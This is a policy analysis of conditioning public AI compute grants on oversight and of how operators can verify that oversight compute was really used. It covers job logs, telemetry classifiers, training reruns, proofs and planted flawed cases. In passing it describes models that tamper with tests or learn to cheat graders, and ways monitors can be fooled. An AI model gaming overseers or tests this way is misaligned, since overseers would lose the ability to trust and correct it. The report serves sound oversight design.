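There is still time to write these conditions. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has moved its November deadline for bids to December 3 for large sites, which has now passed, and to February 4, 2027 for medium ones. After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to open its site. Duties on operators need to be in the contracts, but the Governing Board can set duties on users later, before the first compute hours become available.

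### Six possible conditions

The clauses below are illustrations, and real contracts would need longer definitions. The first reserves the hours for oversight:

> The recipient will use these GPU-hours only to train or run models that check Model X's outputs, and will use those models' verdicts to train, correct or stop Model X.

Without the second half of the clause, a developer could run a judge, ignore its verdicts and still meet the terms. The clause should increase the amount of checking, but its main weakness is that a large developer can move its own chips from oversight to other work. It also rewards compute hours instead of results. In Africa and Mani's experiments, for example, generating and grading eight candidate answers took far more compute than using one, and worked worse.

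To deal with displacement, a program can match only what the developer spends above a baseline:

> For every euro the recipient spends on oversight above 4 percent of its training compute, the program will provide one euro of compute for oversight.

Because the baseline is a percentage of spending on training compute, it rises as the company grows. If that spending goes from €100 million to €300 million, the baseline goes from €4 million to €12 million.

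This condition fails if the company can manipulate the baseline. A company that normally spends 6 percent of its €300 million budget could cut back to 4 percent in the year that sets the baseline. When it returned to 6 percent, it would collect €6 million for doing what it used to do. Averaging the baseline over several years would help, but a start-up may not have several years of accounts.

A third approach is to release support only when an assessor is satisfied:

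> The program will release 30 percent of the hours when an approved assessor certifies the recipient's oversight plan, and the rest in stages while the assessor confirms that the recipient is following it.

Under the Gigafactory tender, public payments for hardware start only after a site has passed a technical audit. Compute hours could be released in stages on similar terms. Certification is meant to make developers plan their oversight before training starts, and staged release gives them a reason to keep to the plan. But there is no agreed standard for a well-supervised training run. A standard based on test scores would encourage developers to train for the tests, and one that required a particular method, such as debate, could become outdated within a year. Releasing most hours late can also exclude small companies that can't pay for the early work themselves.

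A fourth condition would help other developers as well:

> Within six months after training ends, the recipient will publish the size of the overseer model, the share of attempts it checked, the GPU-hours and expert hours this took, and the methods that failed.

With this information, another developer could avoid repeating the same failed trials, which may cost several times as much as the checking in a final run. The usual problem with such disclosures is vagueness. A company can publish ten pages on its "multi-layered oversight process" without giving a single number, so the contract should list the numbers required. Some details should be protected, because a full description of a grader could teach a later model to cheat it if the description ended up in that model's training data. The company could give such details to a public safety institute and publish only the costs and general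 results.

Outside auditors could check what the company reports:

> An auditor chosen by the program may inspect training logs, test saved versions of the model and interview staff. The auditor may do the same for related work on the recipient's own machines.

The last phrase matters most, because an auditor who sees only the public chips can't tell whether the company cut its oversight elsewhere. Companies are also most likely to reject that phrase. Even if a company signs, the condition can fail because few people have the skills to judge a frontier training run, and many of them work for the developers or hope to.

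Finally, the contract needs a penalty:

> If the recipient breaches these terms, it will repay the market value of the hours it used, with interest, and will lose access to the program for three years.

The threat of repayment may be too small to deter companies from taking the chips and ignoring the terms. Suppose a company saves €15 million by skipping the promised oversight and would have to repay €20 million if caught. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, it expects to repay €10 million, so it gains €5 million on average by cheating. To deter it, the program would have to catch more than 75 percent of breaches or, at the 50 percent detection rate, charge more than €30 million. Losing future access adds to the penalty for a company that depends on public chips, but would matter little to a frontier developer.

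Small companies may be unable to repay a subsidy, and a government may not want to bankrupt a promising domestic firm over a reporting failure. South Korea's approach of dropping a team from the next round is easier to carry out because the government doesn't have to recover money the team has already spent.

These conditions work better in combination. Reserving hours does little unless someone audits compliance and breaches have consequences. Only publication can do much good alone, because it provides useful information even if the company changes nothing else.

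### The acceptance test

A developer will accept a condition if the compute is worth more to it than the extra cost of meeting the condition, beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a government offers €20 million of free compute, usable for any purpose, to each of three developers that agree to a certain level of oversight. Assume also that everything they spend to meet the condition goes on additional oversight.

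| Developer | Extra cost of the condition | Accepts €20 million? | Additional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already meets the condition | none | yes | none |
| Partly meets it | €12 million | yes | €12 million |
| Far from meeting it | €30 million | no | none |

The government spends €40 million and gets €12 million of additional oversight, all from the second developer. The first developer takes the compute and changes nothing. The third developer, which may be the one that worries people most, does not join the program.

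A higher offer can be better value. If the government raised the offer to €31 million per developer, all three developers would accept. The government would spend €93 million and get €42 million of additional oversight, so each additional euro of oversight would cost €2.21 instead of €3.33. With different costs, the higher offer could be worse value. But a small pilot grant is not a reliable guide to what a large one could achieve, because the developers that refuse the small grant may be the ones with the most to change.

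Reserved hours are also worth less to a developer than hours it can use freely. Suppose a developer had planned to spend €8 million on oversight and is offered compute with a market value of €20 million that it can use only for oversight. The first €8 million replaces its planned spending. If it values the other €12 million at half the market price, the grant is worth €14 million to it. It would then refuse the grant if reporting, audits and delays cost it €15 million.

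### Frontier developers

For a frontier developer, €20 million is very little. It would pay for about five hours of Anthropic's compute at the company's current rate of spending. One percent of Anthropic's yearly compute bill is about $400 million, close to what the EU and its member states plan to spend each year at all seven Gigafactories combined in the first phase.

The cost of a condition, however, grows with the size of the company. If, as assumed earlier, a new model raises Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent, a one-week delay would cost it about $31 million (€27 million). A condition that delayed a major release by a week would therefore cost more than the €20 million grant, even before legal and audit fees.

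Frontier developers might still accept terms that suit them. A company that already pays for an outside audit could share some of the findings. One that is short of chips may be willing to pay more than the market price for immediate access, and one that expects regulation may want experience with auditors before audits become compulsory. Governments can also offer benefits besides compute, such as security advice or a testing partnership. These incentives are unlikely to persuade a company to double its oversight.

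### Mid-sized companies

The offer is much more attractive to a company that spends about as much as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025. At that size, €20 million is about a tenth of yearly research compute and more than four-fifths of the cost of final training runs. (Z.ai is only a benchmark here, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to get the European hours.)

For such a company, a 30 percent oversight overhead on its final runs would take about €7 million of compute. Suppose experts cost another €3 million, and audits and reporting €2 million. The program could provide €7 million of compute hours reserved for oversight, leaving the company to pay the other €5 million. Adding unrestricted compute that the company values at more than €5 million would make the deal worthwhile, even if the company saw no benefit in the extra oversight.

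An offer of €7 million in reserved hours and €6 million in unrestricted hours should therefore be enough, for a total of €13 million instead of €20 million. But the unrestricted hours can speed up capability research, so the government should offer no more of them than it needs to. Cash for the experts and auditors would avoid this problem, if the program's rules allow it.

Mid-sized companies are likely to object more to disclosure than to the checking itself. Their advantage over larger rivals may be a few training tricks, which a published list of methods could give away. The condition would be easier to accept if companies had to publish only the oversight system and its costs.

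### Universities

Most university groups would accept nearly all of these conditions. They already publish, they usually have no product launch to delay, and many couldn't run a large experiment without free compute. A requirement to publish would change little for them, but a call for projects on oversight could change what they study.

Paperwork is the main obstacle to accepting conditions. Even the largest Gateway award on AIRR is worth only about €20,000, so a €15,000 outside audit would use up three-quarters of the benefit. Small awards should need only a short report and occasional spot checks, while the largest awards should get full audits. Universities also can't easily promise to repay millions of euros. Suspending access to future computing time would be a more realistic penalty, since researchers care a lot about their next allocation.

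### State aid and confidentiality

EU law restricts state aid, which is government support that favors particular companies and could distort trade within the EU. EuroHPC JU keeps member states out of the evaluation and selection of Gigafactories, partly so that nobody can attribute the choice to an individual state. If a national ministry gave one AI company €20 million of compute, the choice would clearly be the ministry's, and the gift would probably count as state aid.

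EU law already gives companies a reason to accept a publication condition. Under the general exemption for research aid, a government can normally cover up to 25 percent of a large company's eligible costs for experimental development without individual approval. The limit rises to 40 percent if the company shares its results widely. A €20 million grant would then require a project with €50 million of eligible costs instead of €80 million.

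Universities face fewer legal problems, because public funding for their independent, non-commercial research generally isn't state aid. Small companies can receive up to €300,000 over three years under a separate exemption for minor aid. At €2 an hour, that is 150,000 GPU-hours, three times the largest Fast Lane award.

State-aid rules also support the case for a baseline. When a government singles out a large company for research aid under the exemption, it must check that the aid will make the project larger, faster or more ambitious. Under Britain's Subsidy Control Act, a subsidy should likewise change what the recipient does and shouldn't normally cover costs the recipient would have paid anyway. A grant that only replaces a developer's own oversight spending would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

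Confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle than the law. A developer that runs its overseer on a public machine has to send the model's attempts to that machine, and those attempts may reveal unreleased abilities or customer data. EuroHPC JU's outline of the Gigafactory contract requires contractors to ensure that all data is stored, accessed and processed within the EU. If that rule applied to users' data, engineers in California couldn't read the verdicts of an overseer running at a European site. The tender lets large commercial customers keep control of their own systems and exempts those systems from some of the sovereignty rules. It isn't clear whether a developer that uses the publicly purchased hours would get the same freedom.

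Vouchers for the developer's usual cloud provider would avoid much of this problem, but the government would then depend more on auditors because it wouldn't run the machines.

### Sovereignty and growth

Governments mostly fund compute to build up domestic industry, and their conditions reflect that. In the first part of the Gigafactory evaluation, "EU added value", which covers strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty, accounts for 12 percent of the total score. Financial feasibility accounts for 40 percent, and quality of service, which combines security and trustworthiness with user support, accounts for 6 percent. No points are set aside for supervising training.

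These aims compete with oversight for the same subsidy. If keeping data in Europe and switching to European software cost a developer €12 million, a €20 million grant leaves only €8 million to cover oversight conditions. A government that adds every condition it wants may get no applicants, or only companies that would have complied anyway.

Officials may also fear that strict terms will slow domestic companies. In a competition for national models, a team that uses a third of its chips for oversight will probably score lower on ability tests than one that doesn't. In South Korea's evaluations, a team with low scores loses its support. A government that also wants oversight would have to award points for it in the same evaluation.

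Sometimes the aims coincide. Hospitals and ministries want models they can trust, so a government could require close oversight of the models it plans to use itself. It could present that oversight as one reason to have a national model, much as the EU does with AI Act compliance.

### What a condition would add to the White House Accord

The largest American developers have already made some promises without any subsidy. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach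 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and that the staff in charge should have enough power to stop models from hacking other systems.

The White House announced no way to enforce the voluntary accord on AI standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

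A compute contract could make one of these promises enforceable, but doing only that would be poor value. Suppose an outside audit costs a developer €5 million and there is a 20 percent chance that the developer would otherwise break its promise to have one. A government that paid €20 million to guarantee the audit would get, on average, only €1 million of additional auditing.

The government would do better to pay for details that the accord leaves open. The auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work and reports to the company's own board. A contract could require the same auditor to record what share of training attempts an overseer checked, how often it raised a warning and what staff did about it, and to send the government a copy. The auditor would already be inside the company, so this might cost little and cause no delay. That makes it one of the few useful conditions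 that a frontier developer might accept.

Conditions could make more of a difference at companies that never signed the accord, which covers five big developers and a chip maker. A mid-sized company that accepted public compute might have its training audited for the first time.

The promises could also become law. Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord raises the possibility of codifying its steps, although Duball notes that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A compute contract should raise its baseline whenever the legal minimum rises, so that the government doesn't pay companies to obey the law.

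## Could a public operator check that the compute was spent on oversight?

A public operator can measure how many chip-hours a project used and can usually use software to detect whether a job trained a model. Neither check shows that the job was useful oversight. The operator needs some of the developer's own records to judge that or, better, a test of how many errors the overseer catches. The operator also can't see what happens on the developer's private machines, so it can't tell whether a subsidy increased oversight overall.

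### What the operator sees

Supercomputer centers log every job so they can charge for it and find faults. At CSCS, the Swiss center that runs Alps, the standard report on a job lists the user, the project account, the start and end times, the energy consumed, the number of GPUs and how busy they were. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulators, found that commercial providers keep similar records, along with customers' identities and billing details. Many also measure network traffic between machines. Customers would find it hard to falsify the hours, because the provider counts them.

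Providers don't normally look at a customer's code, data or model weights, and they design their systems to avoid doing so. An operator may therefore know that a project ran 512 GPUs for nine hours on Tuesday, but not whether those GPUs were grading a model's attempts, generating the attempts or doing something unrelated.

Even GPU utilization can be a misleading measure of how busy a chip is. Guimaraes (2025) presented examples from LLview, monitoring software that the Jülich center is adapting for JUPITER. In one job, the GPUs showed about 100 percent utilization while their processing units were only about 5 percent active. A contract that required high GPU utilization would have counted that job in full.

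Some public operators can ask for more than the logs. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI limit users to the project they described in advance and require them to provide information about their software, data and results when the university reasonably asks for it to check compliance. The university can also halt a program, suspend a user and share project details with UKRI, the public research funder. If a project description promised close oversight, Bristol would apparently already have the right to ask for evidence of it. NAISS, Sweden's national computing provider, reserves a similar right in its *General terms of use*, which let it log all usage to verify that users keep to the terms.

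An operator could use three kinds of check, each more revealing than the one before.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What the user discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job accounting | billing logs and project accounts | chip-hours for each project | who ran what size of job, and when |
| Workload classification | power, memory and utilization readings | the type of job, such as training | physical readings, but no data or weights |
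| Rerunning part of the training | saved versions of the model, data and settings | whether the recorded training took place | nearly everything, at least to a trusted checker |

### Counting hours by project

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives each user a separate ID for each project, to be used only for that project's work. A program could go further and open two accounts for each award, one for overseer jobs and one for everything else. The operator could then report oversight hours each month at almost no cost.

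The hours would be accurate, but the user would supply the label. The total still sets an upper limit on the oversight hours a developer can claim. If the overseer account used 40,000 GPU-hours, the developer can't truthfully claim 60,000 hours of checking on that machine. Publishing the totals would let outsiders make the same comparison. LUMI's *General Terms of Use 2026* already allow the Finnish center to publish a project's name, description and resource usage.

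Job accounting also leaves out human experts, who can account for most of the added cost of oversight.

### Recognizing the type of job

Different kinds of computing leave different physical traces. Training repeatedly updates a model's weights, while inference runs the model without changing them. A classifier learns to recognize these traces from labeled examples and then estimates what an unknown job is doing.

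Early results on classifying workloads came from cooperative users. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2022 classifier that recognized AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, but warns that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) did better with nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to data or weights and without measurably slowing the job.

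The paper's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the runs that weren't training. Even this low rate would produce many false alarms on a machine where training is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 jobs are training jobs. At the paper's error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 495 of them and wrongly flag about 290 other jobs, so more than a third of its flags would be mistakes. An operator should treat a flag as a reason to ask the user about the job, not as proof of a breach.

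In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a separate probe on the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their method needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site, but it doesn't depend on readings the chip's owner could alter. A public operator gains little from the probe on its own machines, because it already controls those readings. The probe would be more useful to an auditor inspecting a developer's private data center.

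In both studies, some deliberately disguised jobs were harder to recognize. A bigger weakness is that classifying a job as training or inference doesn't show whether it was used for oversight. An overseer that reads a model's attempts is running inference, but so are the model that produces them and a chatbot that answers customers. Similarly, a training job may be training either the overseer or the main model. Suppose a program grants a million hours for running overseers, and the classifier labels 950,000 of them as inference. The operator can rule out that the developer spent most of the grant updating a model's weights, but it can't confirm that any of the hours went to oversight.

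### Rerunning part of the training

A stronger check is to repeat some of the training. The developer divides the run into short segments, saves the model's state at the end of each one, and records a hash of the saved files, which is a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the hash is recorded. The checker loads the state from the start of a selected segment, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the state the developer saved. *SciCheck* (2026) uses this procedure and bases the draw on random numbers that don't exist until the developer has committed to its files.

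A checker can catch large discrepancies by rerunning very little. If a fraction f of the segments are false and the checker draws k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10 percent of the training segments are falsely reported, repeating 22 chosen at random gives a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 percent are false, the same chance requires repeating about 230, which is 2.3 percent of the training in a run with 10,000 segments. For a project that used a million GPU-hours, the check would cost about $46,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

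The results rarely match exactly, even when the record is accurate. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model with the same input and random seed can produce different outputs on different types of GPU, and that small differences can build up over a long run. Checking short segments limits this buildup, but the checker still has to allow some tolerance or use the same hardware. Using the same hardware is easier on a public machine, where the original chips are still on site.

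*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that does much of the checking during the run. It fingerprints the model and its data at every update and replays about 1 percent of the updates. In tests with models of up to 2 billion parameters, it almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. At the largest size, training took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory. The AI judge in the 7-billion-parameter experiment described earlier added 23 percent to training time. Verifying a run could therefore add nearly as much training time as a lightweight form of oversight, unless the overhead falls for larger models.

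Outsiders can check the system's certificate without learning the training method, and they can check more if the developer also opens its data. The practical version works only if the developer cannot tamper with the protected program that signs the record.

Ordinary rerunning discloses more because the developer hands over the entire training record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this makes it possible to verify practically all properties of a run, and proposes sending the record to a data center that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could reveal much less, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as too costly and difficult for routine use with large models.

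### Checking where the scores came from

A verified training record can show that a model learned from a particular list of scores, but the operator still needs to know whether the promised overseer produced those scores.

If the overseer is an open model, the checker can run it again. *DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether a given model and settings produced a set of outputs, allowing for harmless numerical differences between machines. If the overseer is private, *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a cryptographic proof that a registered reward model (one that scores answers for training) gave a particular score in response to a particular request. The developer doesn't have to reveal the full model, but it fails the check if it swaps in a model that needs less compute or reuses an old score.

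With reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, proving a score took 50 to 206 seconds and verifying the proof took 2 to 5 seconds. If each proof occupied one GPU, proving ten million scores would take between 140,000 and 570,000 GPU-hours. Proving a random 1 percent sample would take only 1,400 to 5,700 GPU-hours, which a large project could spare. But the tests used texts of at most 1,024 tokens, far shorter than the record of an AI agent's work on a long task.

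Human verdicts are harder to verify privately. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can verify all computations that depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgment, while keeping the underlying data secret. Such verification is possible if the source attaches a cryptographic signature to every answer. A contract could require expert graders to sign their verdicts, although a signature would identify the grader without showing how carefully they read.

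An operator could avoid much of this complexity by hosting the overseer itself. It would then know which overseer ran and how many attempts it read, without seeing the weights of the model in training. But it would see the attempts, and it would still need a training record to know whether the developer used the scores.

### The same grader can serve safety or capability

Even perfect proof that an overseer ran doesn't show what the oversight was for. Suppose an overseer reads the programs a model writes and marks down those that fail on unusual inputs. The model becomes a better programmer, which the developer's customers would pay for anyway. With different instructions, the same overseer could mark down programs that tamper with their own tests, and the model would become less likely to cheat. Both versions could use the same weights, chips and hours, so a checker would have to read the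 instructions to tell them apart.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) faced this problem in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which proposes rules for counting compute under laws that apply above a certain threshold. They would let developers exclude activities that only reduce risks to society and don't improve capabilities. They acknowledge that safety work and capabilities work can't be cleanly separated, so developers would have to justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check. A subsidy for oversight would also tempt developers to relabel ordinary work as oversight.

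Test results don't prove that the compute was spent on oversight either. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a more capable model.

An oversight subsidy's contract could name the failures that the overseer must look for, such as tampering with tests, hiding mistakes or seeking access that the task doesn't need, and count only checks for those failures. The public would then know what it was paying to check. Some of this work would also make the model more capable, but a rule that subsidized work must serve only safety would exclude most useful graders.

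### Counting errors caught instead of hours

An hours target measures how much compute a developer uses, and a developer can meet it without learning anything about its model. Suppose a contract requires 100,000 GPU-hours of overseer time, and reading each of the developer's million attempts once takes 20,000 hours. The developer could run the same weak overseer five times on every attempt, keep the first verdict and ignore the rest. The logs would accurately record 100,000 hours of oversight, even though 80,000 of those hours had no effect.

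A program could instead measure what the overseer catches. It could mix in 200 attempts with known flaws and 200 that experts have confirmed are sound. The table gives hypothetical results.

| Overseer | GPU-hours | Meets hours target? | Flawed attempts caught | Sound attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good overseer, one reading | 20,000 | no | 150 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Weak overseer, five readings | 100,000 | yes | 40 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
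| Overseer that flags everything | 100,000 | yes | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The only useful overseer in the table fails the hours target. Without the sound attempts, the overseer that flags everything would look perfect. With 200 flawed attempts, the catch rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to tell the first two overseers apart but too large to compare two good ones.

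Planted cases have to look like ordinary work, or the overseer may treat them differently. The program also needs new ones regularly, because a developer could tune its overseer to catch only last year's flaws. If the cases go into a live training run, someone has to remove them before the model learns from them. They can test only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

Independent evaluation of the finished model tests more directly whether it behaves well, which is what the public wants to know. But a good result doesn't show that the oversight caused it, because the developer may have used better data or started from a better model. Evaluators should also test general ability, since some of the models in Africa and Mani's study cheated less but had also lost most of their knowledge. The clearest evidence would come from training the same model with and without the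 extra oversight, which is affordable for small models but not for frontier ones.

Planted cases are probably the best main measure for a subsidy, with overseer hours as a supporting record. Hours help estimate what a method costs, and a developer that reports a high catch rate but almost no overseer time should have to explain how it achieved that rate.

### The developer's own machines

None of these checks on a public machine shows whether a developer simply replaced some of its own oversight compute with the subsidy. If it cut oversight on its own chips from 5 million chip-hours to 3.5 million and added 2 million public ones, the operator would correctly report 2 million chip-hours of oversight, but the total would have risen by only half a million.

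*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as one of the few monitoring tools regulators could use now. But each provider sees only its own customers' use, and the records don't cover machines a developer owns. Ansari also notes that the EU, the UK and, before it revoked its reporting rules, the United States all relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check.

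Audited compute accounts could fill part of the gap. Casper and colleagues propose rules that would require a developer to list each activity, explain its purpose, show how it calculated the compute and justify any estimates. For a subsidy, the accounts would also have to cover the year before the grant, and every cloud provider and data center the developer uses.

An auditor can fairly easily check a company's total compute use against invoices and power meter readings. If the company has 10,000 chips, its entries for research, customers, oversight and idle time must add up to 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Invoices and meter readings don't show how the company divided those hours, so the auditor would also have to sample individual jobs, read the overseers' instructions and talk to the people who ran the jobs.

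*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for treaties between countries. Inspectors have to verify the computing that a party declares and check that there is no large undeclared use. The technical methods it describes still need substantial research, including on how to recognize records designed to pass a partial rerun. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. In the example above, a few engineers would almost certainly know that their team had lost 1.5 million chip-hours.

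### How closely to inspect

Closer inspection also creates risks. A checker that reruns training needs copies of the weights and data, which gives thieves a second place to steal them. Physical monitoring can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered a model's architecture and weights from similar signals. Casper and colleagues warn that detailed accounts can expose sensitive information and burden companies. Sastry and colleagues also warn of risks to personal privacy and of power concentrating in whoever does the monitoring, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such schemes.

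Europe's Gigafactories would face particularly strict limits on such checks because the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking wants companies and public bodies to be certain that they alone control their data and models. An operator could report each project's compute hours to a site's Public Governance Body without weakening that control, but it would need the user's consent to rerun private training.

The operator should inspect larger awards more closely. Job accounting is enough for 10,000 GPU-hours. A university with a million hours can reasonably accept random reruns, since it usually publishes its work anyway. A mid-sized company could keep its weights private and use an overseer that the operator hosts, with planted cases mixed in.

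A frontier developer would probably refuse to send its weights elsewhere for a rerun, because they are worth far more than any likely grant. An auditor could instead work on the company's premises, testing the overseer with planted cases and comparing this year's accounts with last year's.
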